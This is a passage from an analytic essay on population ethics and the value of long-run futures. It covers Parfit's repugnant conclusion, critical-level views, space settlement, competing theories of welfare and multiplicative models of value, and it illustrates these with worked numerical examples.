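This reassurance depends on how many resources a life needs before its welfare rises above zero. Take w(c) = √c − k, where k is positive. Welfare is zero when c = k², the best share is 4k², and everyone's welfare at that share is k. When k is 1, the best life uses 4 units and has a welfare of 1, but when k is 0.1, it uses 0.04 units and has a welfare of only 0.1. If k were zero, there would be no best share, because making the lives smaller and more numerous would always raise the total. A human body needs a lot of energy before any of it contributes to happiness. Digital minds that share most of their machinery might need very little, and a civilisation of such minds would come much closer to Z.

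The answer also depends on whether the budget is fixed. In *The optimum growth rate for population under critical-level utilitarianism*, Renström and Spataro model an economy that produces goods and accumulates capital over time, and find that classical utilitarianism recommends that its population grow as fast as possible. A fixed budget suits sunlight better than most of what people consume today, because the Sun's output doesn't depend on the number of workers.

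Even if Z were never the best use of resources, however many were available, Parfit would not accept this as a defence of the total view. He imagines someone who cares only about preventing suffering, and whose view therefore implies that painlessly destroying all life on Earth would be best. That person could not defend the view by pointing out that nobody is able to do this. The resources needed to support a life affect how much of the achievable value a real civilisation would miss, but by Parfit's reasoning they cannot make the total view more plausible.

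### Whose lives are barely worth living

In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) later decided that muzak and potatoes was too simple a description. People like us would not have neutral lives under those conditions. Some would compose long poems in their heads and live fairly well, as some political prisoners have in solitary confinement, while others would find such a life worse than nothing. He suggested instead imagining beings with much simpler minds, whose slight pleasures are like those of cows munching grass or lizards basking in the sun. This version is also more relevant to a planner with limited resources, since simple minds might require fewer.

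Lives can also be barely worth living because they are short. In what Parfit calls Short-Lived Z, each being might have a single ecstatic hour. He finds this version much less repugnant, because some of the best things in life would still exist. *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the repugnant conclusion* goes further and argues that the conclusion as such isn't repugnant, since some instances of it don't seem repugnant at all.

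The same arithmetic applies to the length of lives, with years in place of units of energy. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if each further year adds less value to a life than the one before, a future with a few extraordinarily long-lived beings would lose most of the value available on the total view. The best length for a life then depends on how much it takes to start one. For example, a life that needs twenty years of education before it becomes enjoyable should presumably last much longer than twenty years.

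### Mediocre experience on more planets

Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, applies similar reasoning to self-replicating robots that spread through space to fill it with pleasure. The title apparently combines Parfit's potatoes with Pearce's "utilitronium shockwave". Trammell argues that the resources needed to create an experience are convex in its quality, meaning that each further improvement takes more resources than the last. Robots designed to maximize total welfare would therefore leave mediocre experiences on each planet and use the resources saved to reach more planets, rather than perfect each planet before moving on.

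A small model shows how this could work. Suppose that reaching a planet takes 1 unit of resources, raising its experiences to quality q takes another q² units, and the robots have 100 units. At quality 1, each planet takes 2 units, so the robots can fill fifty planets for a total value of 50. At quality 3, each planet takes 10 units, so they can fill only ten, for a total value of 30.

However, Trammell adds that if the robots have only a finite time to work, expanding further brings diminishing returns, and it is generally better to improve the planets they have. If only ten planets in the model are close enough to reach in time, stopping at quality 1 would use 20 units and leave the other 80 unused. The best plan is then to raise all ten to quality 3, although this was the wrong choice when there were fifty planets to fill.

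Trammell's conclusion is compatible with filling the universe with hedonium, though it suggests that hedonium might be rather dull. It also implies that aiming for a quality other than the best one can still achieve most of the possible value. With unlimited planets, robots that aimed for quality 2 would fill twenty of them and achieve a total value of 40, which is 80 per cent of the maximum.

The best arrangement depends largely on whether each further unit of resources produces less welfare than the last. If it produced more, it would be best to give everything to one being. Robert Nozick called such a being a Utility Monster and objected that utilitarianism seemed to require sacrificing everyone else to it. Parfit thought this was a poor test. The monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as ours, and he said that nobody can imagine such a life even dimly,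 whereas anyone can imagine a life of muzak and potatoes. His reply concerns which intuitions to trust, and it does not rule out that an engineer might one day find a design with increasing returns, in which case the best arrangement would be a few enormous minds.

### Raising the bar

Critical-level views subtract a set level from each person's welfare before adding up the results. Blackorby and colleagues recommend a positive level to avoid the repugnant conclusion, and note that a higher level makes the best population smaller.

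If the level is 3 in the logarithmic example, each life contributes ln c − 3, so the quantity to maximise is (ln c − 3)/c. The best share per person rises from e to e⁴, or about 55 units. A million units then support about 18,300 people, each of whom has a welfare of 4 and adds 1 to the total.

Each view's optimum scores poorly on the other view. At the total view's optimum, 368,000 people each have a welfare of 1, which counts as −2 on the critical-level view. The total on that view is therefore below zero, which makes this future worse than extinction, even though everyone in it has a life worth living. At the critical-level view's optimum, 18,300 people have a combined welfare of about 73,000, which is 20 per cent of the total view's maximum.

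Missing the best share by a given factor loses the same fraction of the value on the critical-level view as on the total view. On either view, doubling the best share still keeps 85 per cent of the value. On the critical-level view, any share between about 25 and 290 units keeps at least half the value, but on the total view that range is only 1.3 to 14.5, so no single share keeps half the value on both. Whether the ranges overlap depends on the critical level. At level 2 they do, and a share of 12 units keeps at least half the value on both views.

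Dividing the budget doesn't help much when the critical level is 3. An even split between modest and excellent lives achieves 60 per cent of the maximum on the total view, but on the critical-level view the modest lives subtract about forty times as much value as the excellent ones add. To achieve half the maximum on the critical-level view, the modest lives can take only about 1.2 per cent of the budget.

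The negative scores lead to a well-known objection. Adding twelve people with a welfare of 1 counts as −24, while adding one person in misery at −20 counts as −23, so the view implies that it would be better to add the miserable person. Gustaf Arrhenius named this the Sadistic Conclusion. Parfit thinks the name is unfair, because people who hold the view would regret the miserable person's existence, but he cannot see how the view could be true. Subramanian argues in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two ‘Despotic’ Conclusions in Population Ethics* that the objection may be less serious than it looks.

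A milder version of the view gives zero value to lives between zero and the critical level, so the total view's optimum scores zero instead of less than zero. But on this version it makes no difference whether people in that range have lives that are almost reasonably good or barely worth living. Parfit suggests calling this the Callous Conclusion. Both versions still imply a weaker form of the repugnant conclusion, in which the vast population has lives just above the critical level. Parfit finds that much easier to accept if, as John Broome supposes, such lives are reasonably good.

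Parfit preferred to deny that quantity can always make up for quality. On his view every life worth living adds value, and the value of more such lives never diminishes, but no number of much poorer lives could be better than enough excellent ones. The obvious difficulty is that quality can fall in small steps, and if a much larger population can always outweigh a slightly lower quality of life, a long series of such steps leads down to Z. Parfit replied that these comparisons are imprecise. At each step the larger population might be neither better nor worse than the one before, and it doesn't follow that the last is as good as the first. In his earlier essay, which defended a related idea about losing Mozart's music and other things of the highest quality, he admitted that the view sometimes seemed "crazy" to him.

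On such a view, if enough excellent lives are within reach, a civilisation that uses all its resources to support contented lizards does worse than one that secures those excellent lives, however many lizards there are. But Parfit accepts that real numbers cannot represent the view, so nobody can say whether the lizard civilisation loses 60 or 99 per cent of the value it could have achieved.

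## A happy human civilisation scored by a linear view

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future that many people would consider close to ideal, and call it "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy, and they live on Earth or beyond it as they choose. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and can join a wide range of groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

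Someone who thinks a good future needs little more than abundance and freedom would call common-sense utopia at least mostly great. On a linear view, it scores almost zero. Most of the shortfall comes from the civilisation's small size, but the civilisation may also produce far less value per joule than it could.

### One star among 20 billion galaxies

Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) defines the "affectable universe" as everything we could ever influence, starting from here and now. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. The observable universe extends to 46.4 billion light years, because the oldest light set out when everything was closer together. The ratio of the two volumes is (16.5/46.4)³, so about 4.5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe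 are within reach.

Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number within reach at 20 billion. Assuming that the rest would not otherwise serve any very good purpose, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would score

1 / (2 × 10¹⁰) = 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

Common-sense utopia is smaller still, since Moorhouse and MacAskill count it as confined to the solar system. If a galaxy has about 10¹¹ stars, and each star comes with about the same resources, a perfect solar system scores

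1 / (2 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10⁻²².

Even this is too generous, because common-sense utopia uses very little of its star's energy. The bodies of a hundred billion people run on about 10¹³ watts, or one part in 38 trillion of the Sun's output. If each person used a thousand times that much for homes, travel and everything else, they would still use only about one part in 38 billion, and their civilisation could score no more than about 10⁻³².

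These numbers are rough. Spaceships are slower than light, so they would reach fewer galaxies than Ord's limit allows. Ord also warns that his limits may not hold if the standard cosmological model is wrong about the accelerating expansion. But even if only a tenth of the galaxies were reachable, a perfect solar system would score just 5 × 10⁻²¹.

The definition of a best feasible future matters more. If fewer than one future in ten thousand involved settling other stars, the best feasible future would stay in the solar system, and a civilisation of that size would lose nothing for being small. Moorhouse and MacAskill think settlement well beyond the solar system is feasible, and even likely, if humanity survives.

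The people of common-sense utopia would probably not notice the loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that enlarging a society need not make its existing members better off, so few of them would have a self-interested reason to want it. They also write that in the 1920s cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, this discovery cut the score of common-sense utopia by the same factor, without making any life in it worse.

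The score is therefore a poor guide to how good a future would be in absolute terms. Moorhouse made this point while answering readers' questions in an online forum thread, *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*. He wrote that the joy, freedom and discovery in a future that achieves a tiny fraction of the best would be entirely real and could dwarf all the good that people have enjoyed so far, even if such a future may sound barren.

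### The same civilisation in every galaxy

So far, common-sense utopia scores low only because it uses a small share of the reachable resources, and any civilisation of its size would lose as much for that reason, whatever it did with its star. To test whether its way of life is also wasteful, suppose that its descendants settle every reachable galaxy and use all the energy there to support people who live as well as their ancestors did. Since no energy then goes unused, the score depends only on q, the value-efficiency of these lives as a fraction of the highest possible.

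Moorhouse and MacAskill expect q to be small, because they think value-efficiency has a fat-tailed distribution across the likely uses.

An example shows how wide the distribution has to be. Suppose value-efficiency is lognormal, which means its logarithm follows a bell curve, and let σ be the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. Suppose also that each future repeats a single use everywhere. The best feasible future is then the one whose use is at the 99.99th percentile, which is 3.72 standard deviations above the median. The median use is e^(−3.72σ) times as efficient as that one. A use is at least half as efficient as the best if it lies at least 3.72 − 0.69/σ standard deviations above the median, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

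| Log-spread σ | Best use, with the median as 1 | Score of the median use | Uses that reach half the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 69% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 16% | 1% |
| 1 | 41 | 2.4% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 1,700 | 0.06% | 0.04% |

By Moorhouse and MacAskill's 1 per cent standard, the target becomes narrow when σ is about 0.5. At that spread, two thirds of the uses would lie between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median efficiency, and the best would be only about six times as efficient as a typical one. So the target can be narrow even if no use of matter is astonishingly good.

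The stronger claim, that most futures lose nearly everything, requires a wider spread. When σ is 0.5, the median future still achieves 16 per cent of the best. It loses 99 per cent when σ is about 1.24, which makes the best use a hundred times as efficient as the median.

A universe of very happy people may also be well above the median, since other likely futures might put most of their resources into things that nobody enjoys. If its way of life is two standard deviations above the median, it scores 42 per cent when σ is 0.5 and 18 per cent when σ is 1. Both scores are below the mostly-great threshold, but these losses are modest compared with the loss from staying in the solar system.

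Moorhouse and MacAskill also stress that future beings could use their resources in an astronomical number of different ways. But having so many options helps an optimiser a great deal only if the options differ greatly in efficiency. If σ were 0.1, the best of a trillion randomly chosen designs would probably be only about twice as efficient as the median, whereas if σ were 1, it would be more than a thousand times as efficient.

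### Wealth, citations and health programmes

Moorhouse and MacAskill first argue for a wide spread by analogy. Wealth, the sizes of cities, the popularity of creative works and how often scientists cite a publication all have fat-tailed distributions. They think the same is true of the value consumer goods provide for their cost and of the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes.

Some of these distributions have causes that don't apply to hedonium. Rich people can invest their money and become richer, and more people notice a widely cited paper and cite it too. But a way of producing pleasure doesn't become more efficient because it is already more efficient than the alternatives.

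Health programmes are a better analogy because economists compare their efficiency, measured as the good they do per dollar. But a programme can be unusually efficient because it treats a neglected disease, and once it has treated everyone with that disease, more money will achieve little. The best arrangement of matter has to stay just as efficient across billions of galaxies.

Some analogies point the other way. Large electric motors turn more than 90 per cent of the energy they receive into motion, so no motor could be twice as efficient. When good designs are already close to a physical limit, the best possible design is only slightly better. Pleasure per joule presumably has a physical limit too, but nobody knows whether a happy human brain is within a factor of two of that limit or a factor of a billion below it.

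Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the vast majority of possible uses of resources have essentially no value. This is surely true if possible uses include every arrangement of atoms, since almost all of those are lifeless. But the width of the target depends only on the likely uses, and people who want to be happy don't choose arrangements of atoms at random.

### How much better the best experiences are

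Moorhouse and MacAskill also draw on reports of extreme experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky described moments of happiness connected with his epilepsy, and thought a few seconds of it worth ten years of life, or perhaps a whole life.

Taken literally, these reports imply enormous ratios of value. If Dostoevsky's few seconds were five, each was worth about 63 million ordinary seconds. If Russell would have traded forty years for five hours of ecstasy, each of those hours was worth about 70,000 ordinary ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill think both men were probably exaggerating, and doubt that either would really have chosen to die a decade earlier for another such experience. They still take the reports as evidence of how extreme the experiences were. They add that Russell and Dostoevsky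 had very similar brains, so other kinds of minds might be capable of far better experiences.

A human brain uses roughly 20 watts whether the person is bored or overjoyed. If joy can be a thousand times as good as boredom at about the same power, then pleasure per joule varies a thousandfold in the same kind of hardware. This is probably the best reason to take the reports seriously here. The possibility that other minds might feel more intense pleasure is less helpful, because a mind that feels ten times as much pleasure but needs a hundred times as much energy is a worse use of resources.

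Russell and Dostoevsky also compare ecstasy with ordinary life, whereas everyone in common-sense utopia is wonderfully happy by definition. The relevant ratio is between their usual state and the best possible one, and neither writer gives that ratio.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also cite a survey that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy report in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023). "Valence" is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and the hypothesis is that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. The researchers ran the survey in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid each respondent $1.75. They received 110 responses and discarded 13 that seemed to come from bots or people not answering seriously, leaving 97 adults aged 21 to 64.

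Each respondent named their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences and rated them from 0 to 10, with decimals allowed. For both pleasure and pain, they then estimated the ratio of the top experience's intensity to the second's. After removing ambiguous and inconsistent answers, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy had 77 ratios for pleasure and 77 for pain, each set with a median of 2. They write in the abstract that "over half" of respondents gave a ratio of at least two, but report 50 per cent in the results. At least three quarters gave a ratio of 1.5 or more.

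They point out that it takes only about six or seven doublings to get from the mildest experience to one a hundred times as intense, but they don't show that anyone's experiences span that many doublings. In a fat-tailed distribution, the gap between the top two values tends to be the largest, so we can't assume that the gaps further down are as wide.

Respondents' ratings also imply smaller differences between experiences than the ratios they state directly. If the rating scale is linear, someone who rates two pleasures 10 and 9 but calls the first twice as intense has contradicted themselves. Among the 64 respondents whose answers about pleasure allowed this comparison, 88 per cent stated a larger ratio than their ratings implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people run out of room at the top of the scale and so rate very different experiences between 9 and 10. But perhaps people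 use "twice as intense" loosely. The researchers accept that some respondents may have exaggerated, and recommend that a future survey test for this.

They also simulated people who remember 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. In each case, a lognormal distribution of intensity matched the survey answers better than a normal distribution. However, they first rescaled all the results to run from 0 to 1, so the test compared the shapes of the distributions and did not estimate the width of the true one.

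We can estimate the width from the median ratio. Suppose the intensities of a person's remembered pleasures follow a lognormal distribution. For the best to be typically twice as intense as the second best, σ has to be about 1.7 if the person remembers ten experiences, 2.6 for a hundred and 3.3 for a thousand. If value-efficiency varied this much across the likely uses of matter, the target would be very narrow.

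Everyday pleasure seems unlikely to vary that much. A level of pleasure reached in only one waking hour in ten thousand comes about once every twenty months. If the pleasantness of a person's hours were lognormal with σ at 1, an hour at that level would be worth about 25 average hours. With σ at 2.6, it would be worth more than 500, or over a month of waking life. Some people might give up a month for an hour like the best one of the last twenty months, but most would surely refuse. A σ of 0.5 seems at least as plausible, and would make the hour worth less than six average ones.

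These figures also give a rough score for the universe of happy people, assuming that engineers could make that one hour in ten thousand last for ever without using more energy, and that nothing better was possible. A civilisation with the usual mixture of good and ordinary hours would score about 18 per cent if σ were 0.5 and 4 per cent if it were 1. It would score less if better designs were possible, and more if the engineers could make everyone's ordinary hours much better without standardising them.

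People often get used to good fortune, so a peak may be hard to sustain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy discuss this adaptation as a possible objection to their hypothesis, and reply that it takes time, so it doesn't limit how intense an experience can be in the moment. That is a fair defence of a claim about human capacities, but a planner who wants the largest total needs pleasure that stays intense for a very long time.

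More intense pleasure may also take more energy. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite research that found fat-tailed "neuronal avalanches", bursts of activity that spread through the brain, in macaques, and suggest that intense experiences may sometimes involve larger cascades. This would hardly affect an ordinary brain's total power use, since most of the power goes to other things. But in hardware that only produced pleasure, a burst ten times as large might use ten times the energy, and the gain in pleasure per joule could disappear.

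All the respondents had human brains, while the claim that value-efficiency is fat-tailed covers everything a future civilisation might do with matter. This makes the survey conservative in one way, since including other kinds of mind can only widen the range. But the width of the range does not determine a happy civilisation's score, because a civilisation that was good at making people happy might spend most of its resources near the top, however wide the range was.

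### Not knowing how fat the tail is

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument meant to work even if the evidence is weak. They say if we are merely uncertain whether value-efficiency has a fat-tailed distribution, the distribution we should expect is fat-tailed.

The mathematics is correct. Suppose we think there is a 90 per cent chance that σ is 0.1 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1, with the same median in both cases. Our overall distribution is the average of the two, weighted by those chances. If σ is 0.1, practically no use is ten times as efficient as the median, so the upper tail comes from the wider distribution. In the averaged distribution, the 99.99th percentile is 22 times the median, and only about 0.08 per cent of uses reach half that level.

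But it doesn't follow that we should expect a narrow target. We think there is a 90 per cent chance that σ is 0.1, in which case nearly every use is at least half as good as the best. A use picked at random therefore has about a 90 per cent chance of being mostly great, compared with whatever the best turns out to be. The figure of 0.08 per cent comes from comparing every use with a best that exists only if σ is 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future by a well-informed estimate of the probabilities, and someone well informed would presumably have a good idea of how much value-efficiency varies.

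The argument does show that the choice of use may matter a lot. If the median use has a value of 1, switching from it to the best use adds 0.45 when σ is 0.1 and 40 when σ is 1. The expected gain is about 4.4, and over 90 per cent of it comes from the less likely possibility, that σ is 1. People who hold a linear view therefore have a strong reason to investigate which uses are best, even if most good futures are probably not much worse than the best ones.

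### Sharing the universe with Locusts

A civilisation can also lose value to rivals. In another blog post from 2012, Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians turn star systems into homes for large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as they can, and produce little welfare, or even create suffering. If the Locusts were sure to take nearly everything, almost all the possible value would be lost. But Shulman noted that an even split, with no resources wasted on the race, could be half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly.

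He argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost as fast. They could expand at close to top speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start to create happy people. Their probes would need to carry instructions for this, but a self-replicating probe already needs vast amounts of data, as well as fuel, shielding and machinery. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might slow it down by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind by the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years.

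The accelerating expansion of space puts all but a limited region permanently out of reach, so the race ends before the Locusts can gain a useful lead. Without this limit, even the Eudaimonians' tiny handicap would eventually be decisive, because the Locusts would surround them and take everything beyond.

The Locusts might also burn up whole solar systems to send their probes slightly faster. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would do the same wherever it let them claim more than they burned, and would stop once few unclaimed galaxies remained. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that this could work for colonists patient enough to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that patience is easier to program into a probe than to find in a human. Another reader worried that colonists might have to use most of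 their resources to defend what they had claimed, leaving much less for happiness.

If the plan works and the Locusts' half of the universe is merely empty of value, the split costs the Eudaimonians exactly half of what they could have achieved. But the Eudaimonians' happy people may be far from the most efficient use of their half, as one of Shulman's readers pointed out. Suppose that these lives are 2.4 per cent as efficient as the best arrangement, like the median use when σ is 1:

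| How the galaxies are used | Part of the maximum |
|---|---|
| All for happy lives | 2.4% |
| Half for happy lives, half by Locusts | 1.2% |
| Half for the best arrangement, half by Locusts | 50% |
| A tenth for the best arrangement, the rest for happy lives | 12% |

On these figures, the Eudaimonians would gain 1.2 percentage points by keeping the Locusts out altogether, and nearly ten by persuading a tenth of their own people to build the best arrangement. Shulman's reasoning about speed also applies to that tenth, since instructions to build hedonium need not take up more room in a probe than instructions to create happy people.

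The same reasoning applies if the colonists divide the universe by agreement. If ten billion people shared the reachable galaxies equally, each would own two. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that many owners would have no use for their galaxies or would squander them, especially if they had little opportunity to trade. But with efficiencies like those in the table, the total value depends mostly on how many owners build the best arrangement.

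## The wrong theory of welfare, or one missing ingredient

A civilisation could settle every galaxy within reach, use all their energy carefully, and still lose nearly all the value it could have created because it was wrong about what makes a life go well. Hedonism, preference-satisfactionism and the objective-list view each have a different best arrangement of matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that acting on the wrong account could be morally catastrophic, even if nobody suffers or complains.

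### Three carefully built worlds

One world contains what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. They are much like hedonium. Another contains minds whose makers gave them desires that are trivial to satisfy. Each mind might want only that a certain lamp stays lit, and it does, though getting what it wants doesn't feel like anything in particular to the mind. A third contains people who have close friends, understand a great deal and achieve difficult things.

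Suppose, with invented figures, that the energy for one rich life could run a thousand happiness machines or a thousand lamp-watchers. A happiness machine has as much pleasure as a person with a rich life, but no desires. A lamp-watcher has as much satisfied desire as that person, but no pleasure. Suppose too that the objective list contains only friendship, knowledge and achievement, which both kinds of simple mind lack. If these three worlds are the only options, they score as follows:

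| World | Hedonism | Preference-satisfactionism | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness machines | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Lamp-watchers | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Rich lives | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |

Rich lives are the only choice with some value on every account, but on two accounts that value is a thousandth of the maximum. Dividing the energy equally among the three worlds keeps about a third of the maximum on each account, which is still not enough to count as mostly great.

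The zeros may be too low, because a happiness machine might want its bliss to continue, and then it would have a satisfied desire as well. Suppose a mind with only bliss and a mind with only a satisfied desire each need 1 unit of energy, and 0.8 of that runs machinery that both kinds need. A mind with both the bliss and the desire would need 1.2 units, so a universe of such minds would achieve 83 per cent of the maximum on both hedonism and preference-satisfactionism. If the two kinds had no machinery in common, the combined mind would need 2 units, and the universe would achieve only half the maximum on each view, the same as if the energy were split equally between the two simpler kinds.

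The objective list's score of zero for happiness machines can also be disputed, because many lists include pleasure. Suppose pleasure counts equally with friendship, knowledge and achievement, and the four add up. A rich life with one unit of each scores 4, while the thousand happiness machines that could replace it, with one unit of pleasure each, score 1,000. The happiness machines are then the best use of the energy. So anyone who accepts that pleasure is good but thinks a universe of happiness machines loses nearly everything needs a further claim, perhaps that pleasure is worth little on its own or that the goods on the list depend on each other.

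Preference-satisfactionism has a different difficulty, which is how to measure satisfaction. If the number of satisfied desires counts, engineers should give each mind as many trivial desires as it can hold. If strength counts, they should give each mind an extremely strong desire that is easy to satisfy, such as for its lamp to be lit. If only the proportion of satisfied desires counts, a mind with a single satisfied desire gets the highest possible score. A defender could count only the desires that a mind would keep after learning why its makers chose them, but the makers could design minds that would keep them anyway.

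### Why the accounts agree about today's choices

The three accounts rarely differ on how to help someone now. Curing a painful disease relieves the pain, lets the patient do what she wants, and leaves her more time for her friends and her work. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most help consists of things like money, education and health, which are useful on all three accounts, and that the objective goods people say they want usually feel good too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the same series, notes that hedonists and preference-satisfactionists both normally recommend physical health, though neither group values it for its own sake.

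This agreement holds because human brains happen to produce pleasure, desire and understanding together, and nobody can yet produce one without the others. Once engineers can, they will no longer be able to decide what to build using advice that suited every account of welfare equally well.

In a note to the series, Forethought suggests why no account of welfare has already been ruled out. Accounts succeed by fitting people's intuitions about familiar cases, and similar evolutionary and competitive pressures shaped everyone's intuitions about those cases. Accounts that agree on familiar cases can still disagree about others, just as different curves can pass through the same few points. For example, y = x and y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) agree only when x is 0, 1 or 2, and when x is 10 they give 10 and 730. Testing the accounts against more cases from ordinary life may therefore do little to settle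 what a designer of minds should do.

*Convergence and Compromise* adds that the gap should grow as people get better at producing exactly what they want. Two groups could agree to cure easily treated diseases, then to end extreme poverty, and then to make many other improvements before they disagreed. After that, each improvement according to one group's theory of welfare might make no difference according to the other's, or make things worse. For example, a life might contain fewer desires as it becomes more blissful.

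People in a future that had gone wrong in this way might have no reason to suspect it. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people could engineer their own and their children's preferences until mediocre circumstances satisfied them completely. That may be fine on preference-satisfactionism, but on the other two accounts their contentment is no evidence that the future is good.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue, by analogy with the hedonic treadmill, that a very good future probably takes more than people now imagine. People on the treadmill believe that one more thing would make their lives nearly ideal, get it, and then notice what else is missing. This is weak evidence, because people on the treadmill might equally be undervaluing what they already have.

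### Minds that someone owns

A civilisation with the right account of welfare could also lose most of the value by treating digital beings badly. If people own digital minds as they own software today, those minds could be much worse off than they might have been, even if they don't suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that owning a being with moral status might be wrong in itself, even if it enjoys its work, and that the inequality between owners and owned might be unjust.

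Death might also be bad in itself. If shutting down a digital mind or altering it enough kills it, there could be an enormous number of deaths. According to Forethought, a critical-level view can be interpreted as the total view plus a penalty for each death. Suppose a mind gains 1 unit of welfare an hour and each death subtracts 3. Running one mind for a day is then worth 24 − 3, or 21. Running twenty-four separate minds for an hour each is worth 24 − 72, or −48, although the same work gets done with the same amount of enjoyment. The difference between these totals depends entirely on whether shutting down a mind that has finished its hour is a death, which the designers would have to decide before they built anything.

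Giving digital beings more rights doesn't remove the risk. If they had full voting rights and their population grew faster than the human one, they would soon have most of the votes. A million digital voters who doubled every year would outnumber eight billion people within about thirteen years. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, on a view that gives special importance to human values, handing over control this way might lose almost everything worthwhile. They think there is often no safe option that all reasonable moral views would rate highly.

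Past moral reforms offer limited reassurance. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty came from victims who could protest, strike and persuade. People slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't do any of these things. Digital minds might not protest either, because their makers could design them never to complain and to enjoy a servitude that might still be bad. A hedonist may question whether it is bad if they really do enjoy it, so people who disagree about welfare may also disagree about this case.

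### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model of how one such error could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

The model draws each factor independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so all values in that range are equally likely. One factor near zero brings the product near zero. Forethought gives the example of a future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. If the third factor rose to 0.99, the product would be about 0.70.

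With five factors, multiplying them gives very different results from averaging them:

| Five uniform factors | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.59 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Draws that reach half the 99.9th percentile | 1.5% | 69% |

The factors are the same in both columns, and none of them has a fat tail. A typical future is mediocre on each factor, so it scores much lower when the factors are multiplied than when they are averaged. The target is therefore narrow in this model because the goods are useless without each other. A future with four perfect factors and a fifth at zero scores 0.8 on the average, but zero on the product, which makes it worth no more than extinction.

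Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future by the 99.99th percentile, but use the 99.9th in this example. At the 99.9th percentile, the product of five factors just misses their 1 per cent standard for a narrow target. At the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64, it meets the standard, because only 0.6 per cent of draws reach half that value. With four factors, 1.5 per cent of draws would count as mostly great, so the target would not be narrow. If value is the average of five factors instead of their product, 62 per cent of draws count as mostly great.

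A future whose factors multiply to a low number can still score high, because scores are relative to the best feasible future, which scores 1. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin 2026) illustrates the model with ten factors at 0.9, which multiply to only 0.35. But if ten factors vary at random, the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, has a product of about 0.11, so a future with 0.9 on every factor would be about three times as good. A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and finm's (2025) summary of the essay, asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01 per cent of futures. With ten factors, a perfect future would score about 9.

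### Whether goods are useless without each other

For some pairs of factors, multiplication is exactly right. The total welfare of a population is its size times its average welfare, so a vast population of beings who feel nothing is worth nothing to a hedonist. Similarly, on a linear view, the value of a future is the energy it uses times the value it gets per joule. But this gives only two factors, and if both were uniformly distributed, about 16 per cent of futures would be mostly great. For the target to be narrow, the two factors would need a less favourable distribution.

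The model only gets to five or more by including goods like autonomy and knowledge, and multiplying these is harder to justify. Most people would think the pleasure of a cat asleep in the sun is worth something, for example, even though the cat has achieved nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a future of happy and free clones could fall far short of the ideal, as could one with a wide variety of happy engineered drones. But a future could fall far short and still keep a third of the value, which averaging the goods instead of multiplying them could also explain.

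Their best example is a person whose life goes well in every way except for chronic pain, severe depression or anxiety. They think this person's welfare may be much closer to that of a median life than to that of the best lives. This does count against a plain average. If the person scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth, the average is 0.74, which is closer to the 99.9th percentile of 0.87 than to the median of 0.5. Multiplying the scores instead gives 0.066, which is much closer to the product's median of about 0.009 than to its 99.9th percentile of 0.48.

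But pain and depression are bad in themselves, so they might lower welfare by subtracting from it. Friends and money may also still matter a great deal to someone in chronic pain, whereas if welfare is a product of several factors, a low score on one shrinks the benefit of all the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare welfare with wealth, which is roughly lognormal and may come from many factors multiplying together. This comparison is limited in a more basic way, because it concerns how people acquire something useful and leaves open how things that are good in themselves combine.

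Even if the goods are useless without each other, the target need not be narrow. If value is the fifth root of the product of the five factors instead of the product itself, futures rank in the same order and value is still zero whenever any factor is zero, but halving one factor loses 13 per cent of the value instead of half. With this formula, 41 per cent of draws reach half the 99.9th percentile, and 35 per cent reach half the 99.99th. The choice between the formulas depends on which gambles between futures are worth taking, and the claim that every good is necessary doesn't settle that. The model relies on the stronger claim that as one good declines, the value of everything else shrinks in proportion.

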